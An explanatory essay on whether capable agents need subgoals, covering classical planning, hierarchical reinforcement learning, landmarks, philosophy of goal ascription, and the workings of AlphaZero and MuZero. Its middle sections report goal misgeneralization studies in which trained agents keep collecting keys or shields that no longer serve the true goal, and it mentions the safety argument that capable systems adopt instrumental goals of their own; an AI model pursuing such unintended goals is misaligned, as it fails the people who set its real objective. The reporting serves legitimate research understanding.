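# Do capable agents need subgoals? AlphaZero, MuZero and end-to-end policies as test cases

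## What is a subgoal, and why have people thought that hard tasks need them?

A subgoal is an intermediate state that an agent brings about because it helps to reach the final goal. Someone who wants to catch the nine o'clock train first gets a ticket, which is useful to her only because it lets her board. From the 1950s on, many artificial intelligence researchers held that a machine could manage long tasks only by breaking them into shorter ones. Some wrote the subgoals into their programs, and others wrote programs that worked out the subgoals themselves.

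Some of the strongest programs of the past decade fit poorly with the expectation that hard tasks need subgoals. DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero perform very well, as do a number of large neural networks that turn observations directly into actions, yet nobody gave most of these systems a list of intermediate goals. Subgoals may never have been necessary, or these systems may have subgoals that nobody wrote down and that take some work to find. The answer depends largely on whether a subgoal has to be specified by a designer, has to be represented by the system itself, or only has to be something an observer can infer from the system's behaviour. It also matters for AI safety, where a well-known argument predicts that capable systems will adopt goals of their own as means to whatever ends they have. This section starts with the classical case for subgoals, which was a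 good one and still partly holds.

### Catching a train, in the terms of reinforcement learning

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a basic loop in which an agent acts on its environment, receives an observation from it, updates its internal state, and acts again.

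For the woman with the train to catch, the state at any moment is whatever affects what can happen next, including where she is, what time it is, and whether the ticket is in her bag. An action is one thing she can do now, such as opening a drawer or walking to the bus stop. The reward is a number, which we can set to 1 if she is on the train when it leaves and 0 otherwise. Her policy is the rule that gives her action, or the probabilities of her actions, in each state.

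The value function gives, for each state, the total future reward she can expect from there under her policy. With the reward just described, that is her chance of catching the train. Suppose it is 0.9 when she is in her kitchen at 8:20 with the ticket in her bag, and 0.6 when she is there at the same time without it. Having the ticket raises the value by 0.3, even though she gets no reward for owning it. Much of the dispute about AlphaZero is over how to interpret such differences.

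Distant rewards usually count for less than immediate ones, because a reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, set slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward twelve decisions away counts for 0.9¹², or about 0.28, of its full value. With γ = 0.99, it counts for about 0.89. The horizon is the number of decisions between the present state and the result that matters.

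The values of neighbouring states hang together by a rule that Richard Bellman published in 1957. For the best possible policy, in a world without chance, it reads:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that the action leads to. If the next state depends on chance, the rule averages over the possible next states. An agent with a correct value function needs to look only one step ahead, comparing the states its actions lead to and picking the best. The difficulty of a long horizon therefore lies entirely in obtaining a correct value function.

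An agent without such a function can look further ahead instead. It builds a search tree by starting from the current state, adding a branch for each possible action, and repeating this from each new state until a branch reaches the goal. With ten actions available in every state, the tree has ten tips after one step and a hundred after two.

### Why subgoals make search cheaper

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, the best-known early program that used subgoals. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes its central method, means-ends analysis. The program compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference between them, and picks the kind of action that does most to remove that difference. If the action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a subgoal, which the program pursues in the same way.

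Our traveller is three miles from the station. A bus would remove that difference, but she needs a fare card to ride it, and the card is in her other coat, so finding the coat becomes a subgoal. She reaches this subgoal by reasoning backwards from the train, which is also why she never considers irrelevant actions such as watering the plants. The designers had to supply the possible actions and specify which action removes which difference. The program then generated the chain of subgoals for each problem as it ran.

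Subgoals can greatly shorten a search. Suppose that catching a train takes twelve decisions, with ten choices at each, and that only one sequence works. There are 10¹² possible sequences, and checking them all at a million a second would take more than eleven days. If the traveller knows two conditions she must meet on the way, one at the fourth step and one at the eighth, she can search each four-step stretch separately. Each of the three stretches has 10⁴ sequences, so she has at most 3 × 10⁴ to check, which takes three hundredths of a second at the same speed.

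In general, with b choices at each of d steps, k evenly spaced subgoals replace one search through bᵈ sequences with k searches through b^(d/k) sequences each. Richard Korf's *Planning as Search* (1987) quantified this kind of reasoning and treated the distance between successive subgoals as a fundamental measure of a problem's difficulty. By that measure, a long task need not be hard. If subgoals stay four steps apart, a task of twenty-four steps requires twice as much search as a task of twelve, whereas without subgoals the number of sequences is squared. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* proves that, under certain assumptions, programs that solve a simplified version of a problem first and then fill in the detail reduce an exponential search to a linear one. By the paper's own account, these assumptions would be difficult to guarantee in general.

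### What the argument takes for granted

The arithmetic assumes that somebody already knows the subgoals, and that they lie on a good route. Some subgoals, called landmarks, are safe because every route to the goal passes through them. If no one gets onto the platform without a ticket, then having a ticket is a landmark for catching the train, and aiming for it cannot lead her astray. Other subgoals are guesses, and a planner that chooses "reach the bus stop by 8:30" may find that no sequence of steps gets her there in time and have to choose again. If that happens often, the advantage disappears. Automatic methods have therefore had mixed results. *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning* notes that Craig Knoblock's 1994 method gave exponential speed-ups in certain cases, and that Bäckström and Jonsson showed a year later that it could produce plans exponentially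 longer than the best ones.

The arithmetic also assumes that reaching one subgoal does not undo another. If she locks the flat, posts the key to a neighbour and then remembers that the ticket is on the kitchen table, she has to reverse those steps, which she could have avoided by picking up the ticket first. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals "serializable" if they can be reached in some order without ever violating one already reached. Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver depends on the subgoals being serializable.

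Rubik's Cube has no such order, at least for the subgoals that come naturally to people. Once a few of the small cubes are in place, the player has to move them again to position the rest, as in every published solution that Korf knew of. He asked whether a solver might manage with a rough measure of progress instead. The 2 × 2 × 2 version of the puzzle has only 3,674,160 states, so he could compute each one's true distance from the solution. The average was 8.76 moves and the maximum was 11. He tried four plausible measures, such as the number of small cubes already in the right position and orientation. None had any positive correlation with the true distance, and the states that looked nearest to solved by these measures were further from the solution than the average state.

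His own remedy kept the subgoals but used macro-operators to get from one to the next. A macro-operator is a fixed sequence of moves that the solver treats as a single move. It may disturb pieces already in place, as long as it ends with them back in place and one more added. Learning all the macros for a puzzle took about as long as solving one instance without them, and after that every instance could be solved quickly. However, the solutions were longer, in the worst case the optimal length times the number of subgoals.

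Two of Korf's side remarks matter for AlphaZero because they already show how little separates having subgoals from having a good estimate of the distance to the goal. He observes that means-ends analysis itself relies on a measure of progress, if one counts the subgoals still to be reached. He also notes that, for any problem, subgoals never conflict if each one is to move to a state one step closer to the goal. He dismisses these subgoals as useless because only brute-force search or an exhaustive table could identify those states. That seems fair for 1985, but an exhaustive table of distances to the goal is effectively a value function, and programs have since learned to approximate such tables for problems far too large to write out.

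### Flat and hierarchical learning

Long tasks also make it harder for a program to learn by trial and error. When a game of eighty moves ends in a loss, the result does not show which move caused the loss. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. R. M. Friedberg ignored it in the late 1950s when he had a machine write small programs at random and credit individual instructions whenever a whole program succeeded. On simple problems, the machine took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have needed.

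Reinforcement learning has better ways of passing credit back, but longer paths still make learning slower. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) describes all the basic algorithms of the field as "flat", meaning that they treat the states as one huge search space, in which information about a reward has to travel backwards along the whole path from the goal to the start. The simplest such learner keeps one value for each state, starts them all at zero, and updates each value as it leaves the state. After our traveller's first success, only the value of the last state before boarding changes. The next success along the same route changes the value of the state before that, and the value of her starting state first changes on the twelfth. Faster algorithms need fewer successes, but they still need a first one, and on the earlier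 assumptions random choices produce one in 10¹² attempts. If she received a separate reward for completing each stretch of four decisions, the odds of completing any one stretch would improve to one in 10⁴.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning tries to achieve that saving. In 1998, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed options. An option is a skill, such as "go to the station", that has its own policy and stopping condition and that the agent can choose as if it were a single action. In the simple form that Dietterich discusses, the programmer has to write the whole policy for each option. In his own method, MAXQ, the programmer instead specifies when a subtask is over and how good each way of ending it is, and the program learns how to get there. The value of a state is then the value of finishing the current subtask plus the value of what comes after.

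Dietterich is frank about the cost. A hierarchy limits the policies that the agent can consider, and if the programmer draws it badly, the best policy may fall outside it. Even a sensible hierarchy can mislead. Suppose that "leave the building" is a subtask and that the front door is the quickest way out, but the back door opens beside the bus stop. An agent that perfects each subtask on its own terms will use the front door every time. (A careful programmer could prevent this by scoring the back door higher, which requires the programmer to know about the bus stop.)

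In experiments in three domains, MAXQ learned much faster than flat learning. This is evidence that subgoals help, but part of the speedup came from letting each subtask ignore information irrelevant to it, which Dietterich reports had a huge effect on speed. He also found that, after learning, the agent often did better if it made a new choice at every step instead of strictly following its hierarchy of subtasks.

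Following this work, researchers call an agent hierarchical if it has a higher level that chooses subgoals or skills and a lower level that carries them out, and flat if it chooses primitive actions directly. A flat agent has no separate part that sets subgoals, but it may still search many moves deep or have an excellent value function.

By that definition AlphaZero is flat, yet it plays games to which the classical argument should fully apply. A chess game lasts about eighty moves, counting both sides, with about thirty-five legal choices at each, which makes more than 10¹²⁰ sequences. In the 1950s Newell doubted that a bare win, loss or draw carried enough information for a chess program to learn from in any reasonable time. He wanted to break the game into goals and reinforce the subgoals that led to success. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, was given the rules and the final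 result of each game it played against itself. It got no reward for winning a piece or sheltering its king, and it became stronger than any human player at chess, shogi and Go. This result is compatible with the classical argument, which compares subgoals with blind search, because a learned estimate of how good each position is guides AlphaZero's search. It is hard to say, without looking at how the program works, whether that estimate replaces subgoals or contains them.

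## What would an agent have to lack to be a counterexample?

People who say that AlphaZero has no subgoals usually mean that nobody gave it any. Those who disagree usually mean that it must have worked some out, or at least that it plays as if it had. These claims are compatible but need different evidence. The difference is easiest to see in a task small enough to solve by hand.

### A corridor with a key and a door

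Seven cells lie in a row, numbered 0 to 6. An agent starts in cell 2 and moves one cell left or right at each step. It picks up a key by entering cell 0, and it needs the key to pass through a locked door between cells 4 and 5. Entering cell 6 earns the only reward, which is 1, and ends the episode. The quickest solution takes eight steps, two to the left and then six to the right, so the agent has to begin by moving away from the reward.

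"Get the key" is a *hand-specified* subgoal if a designer writes it into the program, the reward or the training data. The designer might add a line of code that sends the agent to cell 0 first, pay a bonus of 0.1 for picking up the key, or label part of a recorded solution "fetching the key". (Unlabelled recordings of people solving the task are a borderline case. Nobody has marked the key as a goal, but the people in the recordings had that goal, and a program that imitates them may acquire it.)

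A subgoal is *internally represented* if the trained system encodes it in its own activations or text and uses it to choose actions. Almost any successful agent has to register whether it has the key, because the right move in cell 2 depends on that. But an agent can register this without encoding having the key as something to bring about, just as a person can notice that a window is shut without planning to open it.

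Finally, it is a *functionally implied* subgoal if an observer can infer it from the task or the behaviour, whether or not anything in the agent represents it. For example, anyone who looks at the corridor can see that the agent needs the key.

### What would refute each claim

Each of these senses has its own claim about necessity. The claim that designers must supply subgoals is the easiest to refute. One capable agent whose code, reward and training data contain no subgoals would be enough, and anyone with access to all three can check them. Newell came close to making this claim about chess, and AlphaZero is good evidence against it there.

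Another claim is that a capable agent must represent subgoals, wherever they came from. A capable agent with nothing that functions as a subgoal would refute it. Such an agent is easy to build for the corridor, where it needs only two rules, to move left when it doesn't have the key and right when it does. It reaches cell 6 in eight steps every time. The key appears in the rules only as a condition, and the agent neither stores nor computes anything that amounts to "get the key".

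So the claim is false if it covers every task. Its defenders can reasonably restrict it to tasks that are too large or too varied for a few rules, but it then becomes much harder to refute, because someone would have to show that nothing in a network's many activations encodes an intermediate goal. Researchers look for such encodings with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a concept from the activations. A probe may find nothing because it was trained on the wrong concept. If it does find an encoding, researchers still have to show that changing the encoding changes what the agent does.

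The remaining claim is that successful behaviour must pass through subgoals. A single successful run that skips the intermediate state would refute it. No such run is possible in the corridor, because the door cannot be passed without the key. This is true whatever the agent's abilities, so even one that moves at random will have picked up the key by the time it reaches cell 6.

### Landmarks

The door makes having the key a landmark, a term that planning researchers define precisely. In Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia's *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2004), a task consists of a set of actions, an initial state and a set of goals. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that leads from the initial state to one in which all the goals are true. A fact L is a landmark if the following holds for every plan:

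L is true after the first i actions, for some i between 0 and n.

Having the key meets this condition. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, something is usually a landmark because it is a shared precondition for reaching another landmark, as having the key is for getting through the door.

The definition covers much more than people normally mean by a subgoal. Since i can be 0 or n, everything true at the start is a landmark, and so is the goal itself. If a task has no solution, every fact is a landmark, because there is no plan in which it fails to hold. In the corridor, every cell is a landmark, because the agent cannot get from cell 2 to the key without entering cell 1, or from the key to the door without entering cell 3. By this standard, "be in cell 3" is as much a subgoal as "get the key", even though it is close to the one-step subgoals that Korf dismissed as useless.

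Widening the corridor removes most of these landmarks. Suppose it becomes a room five squares across, with the start, the key, the door and the finish all in the middle row and a solid wall on either side of the door. The agent can now walk around almost any square, so being in cell 3 is no longer a landmark. Apart from the start and the finish, the only landmarks left are getting the key, going through the door, and standing in the squares where the agent has to be to do these things.

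The claim that successful behaviour passes through subgoals is therefore almost trivial where a task has landmarks, but it is usually false for other intermediate states. In chess, for example, capturing pieces is a sensible aim, but a player can win without capturing any.

A landmark is only a fact about the task until a planner takes it up as a goal, so it can also exist without anybody knowing about it. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. Their program therefore uses an approximate search to look for landmarks in advance, then gives them to an ordinary planner as the next things to achieve. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes this as making the landmarks into intermediary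 goals.

Across eight kinds of task, two versions of a planner called FF consistently ran faster when they used landmarks as subgoals, sometimes dramatically so, and another planner, LPG, ran faster in about half. The plans were usually slightly longer. Because these planners also work without landmarks, the experiments are evidence that explicit subgoals are useful, but they don't settle whether any agent needs them.

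### A goal that the program nowhere states

An observer can also infer a goal from behaviour when the task does not require that goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. In Dennett's account, though, the program did not explicitly represent any such idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes the passage as an objection to the view that thinking operates on sentence-like symbols in the head. If the designer's description is true, a system can have a goal that it does not explicitly represent.

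Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, considers several possible sources of such a tendency. The program might contain a general rule for constructing the goal "deploy the currently highest-rated piece" in certain circumstances, and those circumstances might tend to occur early, when that piece is the queen. The program would then construct the goal of deploying the queen as it ran, although no programmer had written that goal. Cummins calls this case boring and sets it aside, but it is the interesting one for AlphaZero, because a subgoal that a system builds for itself would be internally represented without being hand-specified.

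In Cummins's other cases, the program never builds the goal. It might consider its lowest-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores high enough. If the programmers designed the scoring for the middle of the game, where aggressive moves are easier to find, few early moves will score high enough, and the program will keep turning to its queen too soon. Or the tendency might come from the opponents. The program uses mediocre tactics to control the centre, good players exploit them, and it can then protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. Cummins remarks that the goal here is really the opponent's. Or the program might simply execute an instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. He compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching.

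Someone who only watched the games might see the same early queen moves in every case. The designer's description could be equally accurate each time, but it would not show whether the program represented the goal. The agent with two rules in the corridor is like the rubber band, in that it reliably gets the key without representing that as an aim.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of sentence-like symbols reply by distinguishing the rules a system follows from the data those rules operate on. Some rules have to be built in, but the data must be explicitly represented. So even a view that takes internal representation very seriously allows a system to act on a rule without representing it.

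### Whether this makes goals too cheap

If a system can have a goal without containing anything that stands for it, it is not obvious why we couldn't ascribe goals to furniture. Dennett (1981) raises this objection to his own view in *True Believers*. He suggests that the lectern in his lecture room might believe it is at the centre of the civilized world and want above all to stay there. Ascribing these attitudes to the lectern correctly predicts that it will stay put, since a rational agent that had them would not move.

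He replies that the lectern's supposed wishes do not help anyone predict anything. Everyone already knew that it would stay where it was, and he chose the wishes to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the same strategy yields predictions that would be very hard to get in any other way. The strategy also picks out an objective pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the effect on the market will be about the same. An observer who predicted every movement from physics, but never noticed what they had in common, would have missed that pattern.

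Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that Dennett should turn this into a requirement. His "unity condition" allows us to ascribe a goal only if doing so unites episodes that otherwise have little in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus and one movement cover everything it does, so there is no reason to add that it wants food. There is reason to say this of an animal that gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, because those episodes are united by their tendency to bring it food.

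This suggests a first test for subgoals, which is to block the usual route to the intermediate state and see whether the agent finds another. The test works in the room but not in the corridor, which has only one route to the key. If there is a crate in the middle row between the start and the key, the agent with two rules walks left into it and stays there. An agent that goes round the crate, and does the same when the crate or the key is somewhere else, meets Bennett's condition.

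Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, quantified a similar idea. They compared how well two hypotheses explain an agent's path through a small grid: that it is heading for a particular square, or that it is a device following fixed responses. One policy had memorised the way from a fixed start to a fixed goal and got stuck when the start moved. Its calculated probability of being goal-directed was about 0.07. Another policy kept navigating to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and its probability was still 0.9999. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

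### Does the agent stop when the state is no longer useful?

Finding a way around obstacles shows that an agent is after the key, but not that it wants the key in order to open the door. Testing that requires making the key useless and seeing whether the agent stops pursuing it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give this idea a formal basis in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that other action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In their example, a robot has to acquire beans and operate a machine to fetch coffee. If the beans were certain to turn up anyway, the robot could skip acquiring them, so it intends to get the beans as a means to the coffee.

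The definition also excludes side effects. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process, the car's destruction is a side effect, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway. He would not want to start it if he were certain to get the money anyway.

In the corridor, the test is to leave the door open. Cell 6 is then four steps from the start, and fetching the key doubles the journey. An agent that was fetching the key to open the door now goes straight to the right. The agent with two rules still goes left, so it fails this test as well, even though it solves the original task perfectly.

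The test needs care because an agent still has good reason to fetch the key if it cannot see that the door is open, or if it needs the key for a second door. Ward and colleagues handle cases with more than one reason, like the second door, by considering sets of outcomes together. They also show that their behavioural definition agrees with one based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences if the agent is "robustly optimal", which roughly means that it adapts as well as possible to changes such as the door being open. Trained networks often adapt badly, so a failed test is harder to interpret for them.

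Langosco and colleagues found a failure of this sort in a neural network they trained to navigate mazes containing keys and chests. It received a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for collecting keys, but opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which were the ones it already had.

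This network does well on something like the first test, since it finds keys in mazes it has never seen, but it fails the second. Nobody rewarded it for collecting keys. It seems to have learned to collect them because they were useful, and to have kept collecting them after they stopped being useful. A surplus key is not a subgoal, because it does not help the network reach any further goal, yet the network still collects it competently.

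Its behaviour in training would not have revealed this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar environment and compares the true goal of opening chests with one that also values keys for their own sake. In most mazes with three keys and ten chests, an agent would behave much the same under either goal. The behaviour differs in most mazes with ten keys and three chests, because an agent that values keys takes long detours to collect them. Watching an agent only where keys are scarce therefore doesn't show whether it values keys only as a means of opening chests.

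Whether an agent passes can depend on what it experienced in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that collect apples and can pick up shields to protect themselves from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting too many shields and too few apples in longer episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods with no monsters left, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

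Both tests concern only behaviour, so an agent could pass them without representing any subgoal. An agent that failed them is unlikely to be a counterexample, because it would not be very capable. If it could not get round a crate and fetched a key even when the door was open, it would do poorly outside the particular corridor it was suited to.

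## How do AlphaZero and MuZero choose a move?

Reading the corridor agent's two rules shows that neither sets a goal. Instead of such rules, AlphaZero has millions of learned numbers that nobody can read directly, but its overall design is simple. A neural network takes a position and quickly estimates which moves are good and who is likely to win. A search then tries out continuations, applies the network to each new position it reaches, and picks a move based on the results.

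AlphaZero's network is a single function with two outputs, (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The policy output p gives a probability for each possible move. The value output v estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win).

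Either program could choose moves using only the policy or only the value. Schrittwieser, who helped design both programs, points out in his plain-language guide *MuZero Intuition* (2020) that always playing the policy's most likely move makes a very decent player. The program could also play whichever move leads to the highest value. The search combines the policy and the value, and plays better than either would alone.

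### Selection, expansion and backup

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position by repeating a routine, called a simulation, hundreds of times.

A simulation begins with selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then does the same from the next position, until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give MuZero's version of the score, which is based on AlphaZero's:

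score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)) × [ c₁ + log( (N + c₂ + 1) / c₂ ) ]

Q(a) is the average value that the search has found so far after move a. P(a) is the probability that the policy assigned to the move before any search, called its prior. N(a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19652. Because c₂ is so large, the logarithm hardly matters in a short search, and after 800 simulations the whole bracket grows only from 1.25 to about 1.29.

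Q(a) is high for moves that have turned out well in the search. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves to which the policy gives a high probability, and this bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move.

When the program reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position, runs the network on it once, and stores the probabilities for the moves available there. This step is called expansion. AlphaZero uses the network's value output to judge the new position. Older programs of this kind judged it by playing random moves to the end of the game, which is where the name "Monte Carlo" comes from.

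In the last stage, backup, the program goes back along the path it took and includes the new value in each move's average. In a two-player game, it reverses the value at alternate levels, since a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

### A worked choice

Suppose a position has three possible moves and the search has run nine simulations from it. Values range from 0 to 1, and the example leaves out the step of reversing them when the turn passes to the other player.

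| Move | Prior | Visits | Mean value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

B's score is 0.55 + 0.3 × (√9 / 4) × 1.25, or about 0.83. That is just enough to beat A, so the program explores B. If it reaches a new position there and the network gives that position a value of 0.75, B's average rises to (3 × 0.55 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.60.

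Even so, the next simulation goes to A, which scores 0.839 to B's 0.837, because the extra visit shrank B's bonus. C's bonus grows slowly with the total number of simulations. If the averages for A and B stayed the same, C would get its first visit after about thirty-five simulations.

When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits. If it stopped after these ten simulations, it would play A, which has six visits to B's four, although B has the higher average. An average over only four visits may be high by luck, and a move gets many visits only if its score stays high as the search continues. With 800 simulations and the same averages, B would get most of the visits.

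The program compares moves and never chooses a position to aim for. The positions in its search tree are those for which it has collected estimates. The search stays small almost entirely because of these estimates. A search of 800 simulations adds about 800 positions to the tree, while a full game of chess has more than 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves.

### Learning from search results and final outcomes

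AlphaZero starts with random network weights and trains by playing against itself. During training, it chooses each move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited it, instead of always playing the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the priors at the root of the tree, so the search sometimes tries moves to which the policy gives a low probability.

When a game ends, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The program then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

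l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first part compares the value estimate with the result. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The second part compares the policy with π, the share of visits that each move received in the search. In the worked example, π would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. Training would therefore make the policy more likely to suggest B and less likely to suggest C. The last part discourages large values of θ, the network's adjustable numbers.

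The network thus learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from a better network. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) calls this by its usual name, expert iteration.

Two features of this training help explain how it gets around Newell's worry that a win or loss carries too little information. First, every position in a game gets the game's result as its target, even positions where the eventual loser had just played well. These labels are often misleading in a single game, but the chess run in the 2017 paper used 44 million games, and such errors largely average out over that many. Second, in self-play, whenever one side loses, the other wins. Two chess players who move at random will sometimes reach checkmate, whereas the traveller who acts at random almost never catches her train and so has nothing to learn from.

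The visit counts give AlphaZero something to learn from at every move, well before the game is over. But they train the network to prefer certain moves rather than to reach certain states. The program generates the counts itself, and no designer decided that any position was worth reaching.

### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game during its search to work out the position that each simulated move leads to. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules.

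MuZero's network has three parts. A representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A prediction function gives the policy and value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. The search works much as it does in AlphaZero, except that it moves through hidden states instead of board positions.

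Many world models learn to predict what the agent will observe. MuZero's model is trained to predict only the reward, the policy and the value, so its hidden states don't have to correspond to a board or contain enough information to redraw one. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) put it, knowing that an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops.

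To train the model, the program picks a position from a stored game, encodes it as a hidden state, and feeds in the next five moves that the players really made, one at a time. It compares the predictions along the way with what happened in the game:

lₜ(θ) = Σ from k = 0 to K of [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₜᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₜᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₜᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here t is the time of the starting position and k is the number of moves fed in, up to K = 5. The three terms in the bracket measure the error in the predicted reward r against the real reward u, in the value v against its target z, and in the policy p against the search's visit shares π. In board games z is the final result, and Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward term because there is no reward before the end. In Atari video games, z is the sum of the rewards of the next ten steps, discounted with γ = 0.997, plus the search's estimate of the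 rewards after that.

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, which have far fewer actions to choose from. A good Atari score is 21 in one game and over a million in another, so MuZero rescales its values to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the current search tree. This means nobody has to specify each game's score range in advance.

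### What the designers supplied

Silver and colleagues list all the game knowledge they built into AlphaZero. They gave it the complete rules, which it uses to generate positions in the search, recognise the end of a game and score it. It receives the board as a stack of grids, one for each type of piece and others for facts the rules depend on, such as whether a player may still castle. The designers also scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves and counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws.

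The version of Stockfish described in the AlphaZero paper, where it was AlphaZero's main chess opponent, scored positions with handwritten features, including piece values, king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces. It also had a book of openings and a table of perfect moves for positions with only a few pieces left. AlphaZero could have been given the same aids, but it used none of them. A score for king safety is not quite an instruction to shelter the king, but a program that maximises the score will often do so.

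| | AlphaZero | MuZero in board games | MuZero in Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules used inside the search | Supplied | Learned model instead | Learned model instead |
| Moves available in the current position | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied as a fixed set of actions |
| Encoding of the board or screen | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Search procedure | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Final result | Supplied | Supplied | Part of the score |
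| Reward for events along the way | None | None | Changes in the score |
| Piece values, openings, positions to aim for | None | None | No equivalent supplied |

An encoding could bring in more knowledge than it seems to. *WallZero* (2026), which applies AlphaZero to the newer board game WallGo, cites work since AlphaZero in which game-specific inputs made training faster in Go and strategic features made a chess program stronger. But AlphaZero's encoding uses only the basic rules, and its designers report that training worked with many reasonable alternatives. When they replaced the grids that describe chess and shogi moves with a plain list, the final strength was almost the same.

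MuZero has limited access to the rules of a board game, though people often describe it as learning without them. The environment provides the legal moves in the current position and the result when the game ends, but MuZero cannot use the rules to check the future positions it considers during search. The search may therefore include illegal moves or continue past the end of a game, and MuZero has to learn to choose good moves despite these errors.

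Atari is also a less clean case because its games can reward the agent along the way. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the player scores points for eating dots and ghosts, long before finishing a level. These points are not strictly subgoals, because the agent's final goal is to get a high score, but they guide it through the game step by step, much as a bonus for the key would guide the agent in the corridor. Doing well at Ms. Pac-Man therefore does not show that an agent can manage without intermediate rewards. The board games have no such rewards, so they are better evidence that a capable agent does not need hand-specified subgoals.

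### The results, and what came after

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the full evaluation of AlphaZero, reports a 1,000-game match against the version of the chess program Stockfish that had won a leading computer championship in 2016. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that had also learned Go by playing itself.

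Training took about nine hours for chess, twelve for shogi and thirteen days for Go, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. Each game needed its own network. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so the learning method is general rather than any single player it produces.

A year later, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On the 57-game Atari benchmark, its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The best earlier program, R2D2, had reached 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. MuZero scored zero in a few games, including Montezuma's Revenge. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, made better use of limited experience by running new searches on games it had already played. With 200 million frames of play per game, it reached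 a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best previous program.

These results are several years old, and researchers have since extended the algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes later work that adapts MuZero to learning from fixed datasets, environments with chance events, and tasks with complicated sets of actions. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that DeepMind's latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he does not specify which.

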